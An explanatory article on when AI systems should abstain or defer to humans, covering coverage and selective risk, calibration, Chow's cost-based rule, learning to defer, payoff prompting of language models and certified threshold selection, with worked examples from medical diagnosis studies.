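# When an AI System Should Defer to a Human: Abstention Thresholds, Distribution Shift and Answer Consistency

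## What is abstention, and how is it measured?

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer some inputs. It gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it either abstains, giving no answer, or defers, passing the case to a human or another decision-maker. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Someone has to choose the threshold, usually on past cases with known answers, and much of the difficulty comes from then applying it to new cases.

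Abstention is useful in medicine because a wrong diagnosis can send a patient to the wrong treatment, while a referral takes some of a doctor's time. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic agent, a language model that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and names a disease. They ran it five times on each of 551 cases from hospital records and used the agreement among the five diagnoses as the confidence score. When the agent answered every case, it was wrong on 52. With a threshold of 0.90, it answered 272 and was wrong on 3. The other 279 cases would have gone to a clinician, who would have seen the remaining 49 errors but also unnecessarily checked 230 correct diagnoses.

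The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that a Dutch team tried a similar design on 41,469 past breast-screening examinations. The team chose its thresholds on half of the data. Labelled examples kept apart from training and used this way are called a calibration set. On the other half, the AI model alone decided the 38% of examinations where its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. This approach detected 6.6 cancers per thousand examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything. It would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman. The model gave her scan a low probability of malignancy with low uncertainty, and because a threshold lets through errors made with high confidence, no radiologist would have looked at it.

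### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a system meets $N$ inputs. For input $i$ it produces an answer $\hat y_i$ with confidence score $s_i$, and the right answer is $y_i$. With the threshold at $\tau$, two quantities describe what happens:

$$\text{Coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau],\qquad \text{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\ne y_i]}{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

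The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage is therefore the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The diagnostic agent had coverage of 272/551, or 49.4%, and selective risk of 3/272, or 1.1%. If a system answers nothing, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

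The table uses ten invented answers to show how the two quantities change together. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that answer's score.

| Score | Answer | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10 | 0 |
| 0.92 | right | 20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 30 | 33.3 |
| 0.85 | right | 40 | 25 |
| 0.80 | right | 50 | 20 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 60 | 33.3 |
| 0.65 | right | 70 | 28.6 |
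| 0.60 | wrong | 80 | 37.5 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 90 | 44.4 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100 | 50 |

A threshold of 0.80 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, while a threshold of 0.60 gives 80% coverage and 37.5% risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and a lower curve is better. In this example, risk is zero at the lowest coverage, jumps to 33.3% when the wrong answer at 0.90 is included, falls to 20% at 50% coverage, and then rises unevenly to 50% at full coverage. A stricter threshold does not always lower the risk. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 drops two right answers and keeps the wrong one, so risk rises from 20% to 33.3%.

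*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of decision models, which assign a probability to each answer in a given list. The main model was wrong on 18.5% of a benchmark sample when it answered everything. With a threshold of 0.8, it answered 67.9% of the sample (its coverage) and was wrong on 5.0% of those answers (its risk). With a threshold of 0.9, coverage fell to 56.0% and risk to 2.6%. The curve of risk against coverage is usually smoother with more data.

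Neither coverage nor risk means much without the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models. A cautious one answers only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder one answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions asked, the cautious model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the bolder model gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). But the bolder model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions whose answers had the highest scores. To tell which model abstains better, one has to compare their risk at the same coverage.

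### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its numbers match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten answers above, five right and five wrong, form 25 such pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.92 outscore all five wrong ones, those at 0.85 and 0.80 outscore four each, and the one at 0.65 outscores three. The right answer therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of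 0.84.

Another summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

where $r(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$. With ten answers, coverage moves in steps of a tenth and the area is roughly the mean of the ten risks in the table, 0.27. The AURC mixes ranking with plain accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors gets a smaller area even if its scores rank no better. Rabanser and Papernot separate the two by comparing the curve with a perfect ranking. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, a perfect ranking has zero risk up to coverage $a$, and a risk of $1-a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. In the example $a$ is 0.5. At half coverage a perfect ranking would have had no errors where the actual one has 20%. At 80% coverage the perfect ranking also has a risk of 37.5%, so no better score could have helped there, only a better model.

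Calibration needs different arithmetic. The standard summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their mean score. If we split the ten answers into the five with the highest scores and the five with the lowest, the top five have a mean score of 0.884 and 80% are right, while the bottom five have a mean of 0.57 and 20% are right. The ECE is 0.227, all of it from overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on how the bins are drawn, as it does with these ten answers.

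These scores rank answers decently but are badly calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the opposite example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a score of 0.6 to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold on it accepts every answer or rejects every answer.

Good ranking does not determine where the threshold should go. If all ten scores are halved, their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.84 and the risk-coverage curve is unchanged. But at a threshold of 0.80 the system now answers nothing, and the threshold must drop to 0.40 to recover the same five answers. Something similar happened to the diagnostic agent when Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues swapped the software that measures how close two diagnoses are in meaning. At a threshold of 0.85,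 one version kept 73.9% of cases and another 62.6%, and the version that kept more was no more accurate on the cases it kept. Calibration gives a threshold a meaning in advance. If a score of 0.9 stands for a 90% chance of being right, then knowing how bad an error is relative to a referral is enough to set the cut-off.

Recalibrating a score does little to improve how it ranks answers, though. If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the system accepts the same answers at every coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities and so can reorder answers slightly. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, it reduced the calibration error but left the gap to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, narrowed that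 gap most.

When a model's confidence scores only weakly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining on low scores withholds many right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. The AUROCs they collected for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact percentages depend on how the simulated scores are distributed, which an AUROC alone does not determine, but a large loss of right answers seems hard to avoid in that range.

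### Thresholds, learned abstention and refusal

Whoever runs the system can apply a threshold after the model has answered, and can change it without changing the model. A developer can instead train the model to produce "I don't know" as one of its answers. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this learned behaviour from deferral, which the caller can impose at any threshold. An application can use both, accepting "I don't know" when it appears and deferring any other answer with a low score. A model can also choose whether to delegate before it answers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train models to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system.

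A model trained to abstain typically occupies a single point on a risk-coverage plot, while varying a threshold traces a curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a training method that rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Retraining with other rewards for abstaining barely changed the model's coverage. At the same coverage, the TruthRL model had lower risk than the original model with a threshold, but mostly because training had improved its answers. Of the questions the TruthRL model declined to answer, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for questions withheld by a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

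Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They left one copy of a language model unchanged and trained a separate component to score its answers to trivia questions. Using this score instead of a calibrated score from the original model raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the answering model itself to abstain brought no consistent gain, although those training runs were small. Keeping the abstention decision outside the model therefore seems to sacrifice little performance, and the threshold stays adjustable.

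Selective prediction does not cover policy refusals, because they do not depend on the model's confidence. A chatbot that declines to explain how to build a weapon may well be able to answer correctly, but its developer has ruled the topic out.

### Distribution shift

Every figure so far describes one particular set of inputs. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs or labels in deployment differ from those used to fit the model or its threshold. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, note that most earlier selective classification methods assumed no such shift.

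Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats that must then recognise paintings of cats. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. In the example from *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), developers train a pneumonia classifier while the disease is rare, and hospitals use it after the disease has spread. X-rays of pneumonia look the same as before, but they make up a larger share of the total.

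New classes can also appear. If the same classifier can answer only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" but must now identify tumours too, it will be wrong on every tumour, whatever score it gives. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. Terminology varies, and Liang and colleagues use "label-shifted" for what others call out-of-distribution inputs.

In many systems the answer options are part of the input, so they can change from one request to the next. Allahyar and colleagues illustrate their decision model with a damaged parcel, for which the options have these probabilities: refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11, ask for more information 0.04. Suppose the shop runs out of stock and removes "replace" from the list. If the model's raw scores for the other options don't change, the probability of "refund" rises to 0.64/0.79, or 0.81. With a threshold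 of 0.80, the system would have deferred this case before but now acts on it, even though it has no new information about the parcel. The rise is justified only if the right action is among the three remaining options.

### Black-box access

The available confidence scores depend on how one accesses the model. With black-box access, one can use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, internal states or gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights). Most customers who send questions to a commercial model through an API (a programming interface) have this kind of access. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users and the software that acts on a model's output see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it.

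A customer can still ask the model how sure it is, which gives verbalized confidence, a probability stated in words or digits, or measure how often its answers agree. Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples from one unchanged prompt that give the most common answer, and rephrasing consistency is the share of rewordings of a question on which the model repeats its original answer. These agreement scores are coarse. Five rewordings allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many answers tie and coverage changes in jumps as the threshold moves. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates verbalized confidence and self-consistency by AUROC alone, on the grounds that neither needs to be a well-scaled probability to rank answers. That is reasonable for comparing scores, but using a score to defer cases also requires choosing a threshold.

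## How do costs set the point of deferral?

If a calibrated score gives the probability $p$ that an answer is right, the costs of an error and of a referral determine the best threshold. Chow derived the rule in papers from 1957 and 1970, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, a right answer costs nothing and deferring costs $r$. An answer then has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, while a deferral costs $r$ whatever $p$ is. Answering is at least as cheap when

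$$(1-p)L\le r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{r}{L}.$$

If an error costs 100 and a referral costs 4, the threshold is 0.96. Only the ratio matters, so costs of 1,000 and 40 give the same threshold. Someone still has to judge how much worse a missed disease is than ten minutes of a doctor's time, but that judgment requires no knowledge of the model.

Chow's 1970 paper also allows right answers to have a cost. If $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the costs of an error, a rejection and a right answer, the system should answer when

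$$p\ge 1-t,\qquad t=\frac{W_r-W_c}{W_e-W_c}.$$

Here $t$ is the largest chance of error at which the system still answers. No accepted answer has a greater chance of being wrong, so the selective risk cannot exceed $t$. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for language models, where a confidence threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among answers below 20% if confidence is perfectly calibrated.

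The actual risk is usually well below the bound, because most accepted answers score above the threshold. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes and a single measurement, which follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, a system that always answers is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. With a threshold of 0.90, it rejects 52% of inputs and is wrong on 3.7% of the rest, compared with a bound of 10%. An error rate of 10% among the answers would require a lower threshold, so fitting a threshold to a target error rate is a different task from minimizing cost.

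At the threshold, the chance of error is $t$, and Chow showed that this is also the rate at which further rejections remove errors. If $t$ is 0.1, deferring ten more cases at the threshold removes, on average, one error and nine correct answers.

Chow's 1957 paper also covers errors with different costs. Its rule is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of the decision's costs under each possible truth, weighted by the probability of that truth. Suppose that missing a disease costs 100, treating a healthy patient costs 10, and a review by a perfect doctor costs 4. If $q$ is the probability of disease, the expected cost is $100q$ for sending the patient home and $10(1-q)$ for treating. The system should send the patient home when $q$ is below 0.04, treat when $q$ is above 0.60, and defer in between. It would therefore defer on a patient with a 95% probability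 of being healthy, but treat one with only a 65% probability of being ill. These decisions require a separate confidence threshold for each answer, 96% for healthy and 60% for ill, rather than a single threshold for both.

All of this assumes that $p$ is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds make sense if, for example, a model overstates its confidence for one diagnosis but not for others.

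Chow's theory also has a tempting by-product. Since the cases at each level of $t$ have a known chance of error, one can calculate the overall error rate from the rejection rates alone, with no labels:

$$E(t)=-\int_0^t u\,dR(u),$$

where $R(u)$ is the share of inputs that the system rejects at level $u$, and $E(t)$ is the number of wrong answers as a share of all inputs. In another paper in Agrawala's collection, Fukunaga and Kessell tested this calculation on simulated data. When they had to estimate the parameters of the distributions from samples, it underestimated the actual error. The model was in effect grading itself, and its overconfidence carried over into the grade.

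### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The threshold of 0.96 assumes that the human is always right. If the human gets the case wrong with probability $h$, and that error costs as much as the model's would, deferring costs $r+hL$. The system should defer when

$$(1-p)L>r+hL,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<1-\frac{r}{L}-h.$$

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 4 and the human reviewer is wrong on 6% of cases. Deferring then costs 10 on average, so the system should defer when its confidence is below 0.90. Each additional percentage point of human error lowers this threshold by 0.01, so at 30% human error it is 0.66. When there are only two possible answers, a calibrated system's confidence in the likelier one is always at least 0.5, so it should never defer to a human who is wrong on more than 46% of cases.

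The diagnostic agent of Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues made 52 errors when it answered every case, which would cost 5,200. With the threshold at 0.90, the 3 remaining errors would cost 300 and the 279 reviews 1,116. If clinicians were wrong on 6% of the deferred cases, their errors would add about 1,674, for a total of 3,090. The agent's agreement score is not a probability, so 0.90 may not be the best cut-off for it. Deferral at that cut-off would save money as long as clinicians were wrong on fewer than 13.6% of the deferred cases. That limit is four points below the agent's own error rate on those cases, 17.6%, because each review also has a cost.

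### When human skill varies from case to case

A single value of $h$ leaves out differences between cases that can reverse the decision. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (advanced scarring) and the model at diagnosing early fibrosis.

If radiologists have error rates of 2% on cirrhosis and 20% on early fibrosis (both invented), and the costs stay at 100 and 4, the threshold should be 0.94 for suspected cirrhosis and 0.76 for suspected early fibrosis. At a confidence of 0.85, an answer from the model has an expected cost of 15, while a referral has an expected cost of 6 for cirrhosis and 24 for early fibrosis. The system should therefore defer the cirrhosis case and answer the fibrosis case, although its confidence is the same in both. The rule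 has to compare the model's chance of error with the human's on each case.

The CT study used a separate decision model to combine its model with radiologists. The combined system cut the number of scans needing a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Its Obuchowski index, a version of AUROC for conditions with several ordered stages, was 0.92 on the internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external test sets.

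Researchers call the general approach learning to defer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats ordinary abstention as the special case of learning to defer with one expert and a constant cost. It also describes an influential formulation by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in which a classifier has an extra "defer" output beside its ordinary labels and defers whenever that output has the highest score.

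To train such a classifier, one needs the human's answer $m$ to each training case as well as the right answer $y$. Training cannot simply minimize the number of errors, because a tiny change in the scores usually changes no decision and so gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimize a smooth substitute based on cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. With no review cost, it is

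$$\ell=-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}},$$

where the scores $s$ are positive and add up to 1 over all the labels and the "defer" output. The first term raises the score of the right label. The second raises the score for deferring, but only on cases that the human got right.

Suppose that on a given kind of case the human is right with probability $c$, and label $k$ is right with probability $\eta_k$. The average loss is lowest when the score for label $k$ is $s_k=\eta_k/(1+c)$ and the score for "defer" is $s_{\text{defer}}=c/(1+c)$. The "defer" score is highest exactly when $c$ exceeds every $\eta_k$, so the system defers when the human is more likely to be right than the system's best answer.

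This result assumes a model flexible enough to reach those scores. Mao reports that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) later found that training a more limited family of models on this loss can miss a perfect combination of answering and deferring, even if the family contains one. In a two-stage version, the developer first trains the predictor in the usual way and then trains only the deferral rule. This suits large models, which few users can retrain.

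The second stage can choose among several experts. If expert $j$ charges $r_j$ and has an error rate of $h_j(x)$ on case $x$, the system compares $(1-p)L$ with $r_j+h_j(x)L$ for every expert and chooses the option with the smallest value. The table gives invented costs for a model that is 85% confident, where an error again costs 100.

| Who decides | Common condition | Rare condition |
|---|---|---|
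| Model | 15 | 15 |
| General doctor (review cost 4) | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 25 = 29 |
| Specialist (review cost 12) | 12 + 2 = 14 | 12 + 5 = 17 |

The general doctor should take the common condition, and the model should answer the rare one itself. If the model's confidence in the rare case fell to 0.80, the expected cost of its answer would rise to 20, and deferring to the specialist would have the lowest expected cost. An expert can also be a larger, more expensive model, in which case $r_j$ is mostly the price of computation.

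Better deferral rules can save a lot of human work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, modified learning to defer to account for the uncertainty of each diagnosis. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, their method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without this change. Both versions reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right.

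### A fixed number of reviews

Many organizations have a fixed number of reviewers, so they cannot buy another review for 4 whenever it would be worthwhile under the formula. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 cases a day and can review 200 of them. If the human error rate is the same for every case, the clinic should review the 200 with the lowest confidence, which sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the confidence scores. Chow's 1957 paper proves that, for a given rejection rate, no other rule leaves fewer errors, again provided that the probabilities are right.

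The costs still determine whether the clinic should use all its review slots or add more. If the 20th percentile is 0.95, the clinic should leave some slots empty, because for cases between 0.90 and 0.95 an answer from the model has a lower expected cost than a review. If the 20th percentile is 0.80, the clinic is short of reviewers. One more review at that point would avoid an expected model error cost of 20 and add 6 in expected human error and 4 in reviewing time. The net gain is 10, so the clinic could pay up to 10 more for that extra review.

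When human skill varies, the clinic should rank cases by what a review would gain rather than by the model's confidence. Suppose the doctor has one review slot left and two cases to choose from. In the first, the model is 60% confident and the doctor has a 35% error rate, so a review gains $40-35-4=1$. In the second, the model is 80% confident and the doctor has a 2% error rate, so a review gains $20-2-4=14$. A threshold on confidence would send the doctor the first case, even though reviewing the second gains more.

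With coarse scores, a threshold alone may not be able to defer the desired share of cases. If 15% of cases score 0.6 or less and the next 20% all score 0.8, a threshold can defer 15% or 35% of cases, but not 20%. In an extreme example from Chow's 1970 paper, the measurements of two classes overlap, and one class is twice as likely as the other throughout the overlap. The system can reject three-eighths of its inputs and make no errors, or reject none and be wrong on one-eighth. To reject a share in between, it has to choose at random among the tied cases. A clinic whose confidence score comes from a few repeated answers will often have to break ties the same way or use a second score.

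A percentile of past scores also fixes the number of referrals only while new scores follow the same distribution.

### Harder cases and longer queues

Auditing doctors' ordinary work is the easiest way for an organization to estimate $h$, but the estimate can be too low for deferred cases. Deferral removes the easy cases from the doctors' work, and a scan that is too blurred for the model may also be too blurred for the radiologist. If doctors are wrong on 6% of all cases but 15% of the deferred ones, using 15% in the formula lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81.

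That correction can go too far, because the threshold should depend on how often humans err on cases near it, and the average over all deferred cases includes much harder ones. Suppose the doctors' average error rate of 15% combines a rate of 30% on the cases where the model is least confident with 8% on those it scores between 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold of 0.81, the system would answer a case scored 0.85 at an expected cost of 15, while deferring to a doctor would have an expected cost of 12. It is better to estimate human error separately for different score ranges.

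Cases that are hard for the model aren't necessarily hard for people, as the radiologists' advantage on cirrhosis suggests. The reviewers' error rate on deferred cases could therefore be higher or lower than their average, so it has to be measured for each combination of task, model and reviewers.

The number of referrals may matter too, if reviewers make more mistakes when they are busier. Let $h(v)$ be the human error rate when the system defers a share $v$ of all cases. The total cost of deferral, per case received, is $v\,(r+h(v)L)$. Deferring slightly more adds cost at the rate

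$$r+\bigl(h(v)+v\,h'(v)\bigr)L,$$

where $h'(v)$ is how fast the error rate rises with the load. The extra term is the harm that one more referral does to all the others in the queue. As an invented example, let $h(v)=0.04+0.10v$. At a deferral rate of 20%, the error rate is 6%, which would give the familiar threshold of 0.90. But the extra term adds another 2 points, so the threshold should be 0.88. The lower threshold then reduces the number of referrals and with it the error rate, so one has to repeat the calculation until the threshold and the deferral rate agree.

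How the system presents a case could also change $h$. According to the CT study, showing radiologists the AI's result can bias them without their noticing, and senior radiologists may put their own judgment first. The same doctor's error rate could therefore depend on whether they saw the model's uncertain answer before reading the scan. The study also describes CoDoC, a deferral system that uses a model's confidence scores to draw on the complementary strengths of AI and radiologists.

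Retrospective studies can easily miss these effects. The Dutch breast-screening comparison, for example, used past examinations. If the AI took over 38% of the examinations, radiologists would read a smaller and probably more difficult set. They might read more carefully, with more time for each scan, or they might tire sooner. Liu and colleagues' reduction from 69% to 36% would shorten the queue, but it does not by itself establish how accurately doctors would diagnose the patients left in it. Measuring $h$ requires reviewers to work on the deferred cases at a realistic pace, with the same information on the screen as in practice.

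### Telling a model the payoffs

One could also tell a language model what right and wrong answers are worth and let it decide whether to answer, instead of applying a threshold from outside. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose doing this in benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under the usual grading, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

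They suggest stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. (This $t$ is a confidence level, whereas Chow's $t$ is a chance of error.) A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. The expected score of an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. This is Chow's rule with a reward for right answers. A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

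The models tested so far mostly don't follow this arithmetic. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three benchmarks of different difficulty, with penalties for a wrong answer ranging from 0.1 to 100. The optimal threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.99 over that range, yet the models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones, and their stated confidence barely changed. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

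Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also announced a reward for "I don't know". They asked GPT-5 mini 14,267 factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned $\gamma$. The model would therefore maximize its expected score by answering only when its probability of being right was above a threshold of $(1+\gamma)/2$. The table compares this threshold with what the model did.

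| Announced reward for "I don't know" | Best threshold | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 84.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8 | 41.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9 | 41.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2 | 41.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8 | 40.0 |

Mentioning a reward for saying "I don't know" reduced coverage by 16 percentage points, but raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced it by only another 4 percentage points. With the reward at 0.8, the model's answers earned 0.2 points each on average, a quarter of what it would have earned by abstaining.

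The model also responded oddly to more extreme payoffs. When Zong and colleagues kept the reward for "I don't know" at 0.4 and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, selective risk went from 41.8% to 42.5%, a difference within the margin of error. When they instead raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40, abstaining was always the better choice, because a right answer earned only 1. The model abstained more, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. It seems to use payoffs only as a rough cue to be more careful.

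Prompting can sometimes improve which questions a model declines, but it is a poor way to set a threshold that depends on costs. The full I-CALM prompt combines payoffs and a request for stated confidence with five short principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. With a reward of 0.4, adding the principles lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 68.9% to 56.4% and its selective risk from 41.8% to 35.5%. Zong and colleagues then compared the prompt with an external threshold on stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini, the external threshold gave a lower risk of 32.3%. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the two were nearly equal. For the much weaker Llama-3-8B, the prompt gave the lower risk, 51.5% against 57.1%.

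Wang and colleagues also tried applying the optimal threshold outside the model, to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano improved most, from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores remained negative, so each model would have done better by never answering. The formula was correct, but the models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, with a calibration error of 0.84. The optimal threshold at a penalty of 10 is also about 0.91, so many wrong answers got through. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, and later training may have improved how models respond to payoffs. For now it is safer to apply the threshold outside the model and to check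 it against labelled cases before relying on it.

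## How can a threshold be certified?

An organization that cannot rely on its model's stated confidence can choose the threshold from labelled cases instead. The simplest method is to compute the selective risk at every threshold on a calibration set and take the loosest threshold that meets the target. For example, if the target is 5% and the system answers 400 calibration cases at a threshold of 0.70 and gets 19 wrong, the observed risk is 4.75%, so 0.70 meets the target.

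This method is too optimistic. Even if the true risk at 0.70 were exactly 5%, about half of all calibration sets would show a risk of 5% or less. Searching over many thresholds makes the problem worse. If the system answers 100 calibration cases at a threshold with a true risk of 7%, it has a 29% chance of making five errors or fewer. The more thresholds one tries, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new cases. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) call this a winner's curse in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*.

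Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often the naive method fails. They simulated sets of 200 calibration cases, chose a threshold from each set, and tested it on 5,000 new cases from the same distribution. The risk on the new cases exceeded the 5% target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. On real data, split at random so that there was no distribution shift, the risk exceeded the target in 20% to 68% of splits when detecting faulty machines by their sound, and in 34% to 52% when detecting AI-generated images.

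### Testing thresholds in order

A certified method replaces the observed risk with an upper bound on the true risk and limits how the search for a threshold can use the data.

1. Choose a target risk $\alpha$ and a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$, here 5% and 10%. Split the labelled cases at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to pick candidate thresholds, and order them from strict to loose.
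3. On the second half, start with the strictest candidate. Count the answers $n$ and the errors $x$ among them, and compute an upper bound on the selective risk.
4. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, go on to the next candidate. At the first failure, stop and use the last candidate that passed. If the strictest candidate fails, certify nothing.

The bound comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934). For a fixed threshold and a given number of answers, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The upper bound $b$ is the error rate at which $x$ errors or fewer would have a probability of only $\delta$:

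$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

If the true risk were higher than $b$, observing so few errors would be unlikely. For any one threshold, the bound $b$ falls below the true risk in at most 10% of calibration sets.

The table shows an invented example with 500 cases in the second half.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed risk (%) | 90% upper bound (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
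| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | pass |
| 0.85 | 190 | 4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | pass |
| 0.80 | 250 | 9 | 3.6 | 5.6 | fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 330 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.6 | not tested |
| 0.70 | 400 | 19 | 4.8 | 6.4 | not tested |

The procedure certifies 0.85, which gives 38% coverage. The naive method would have chosen 0.70. The bound at 0.75 is also below 5%, but the procedure stops before reaching it.

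Stopping at the first failure makes the guarantee hold for the whole search. The procedure must pass every candidate on the way to a later one, so it can certify a threshold whose true risk is above 5% only if it passes the first such candidate in the order. The probability of passing that candidate is at most 10%, however many candidates come later. If the search continued after a failure, each further risky candidate would have its own chance of being wrongly certified.

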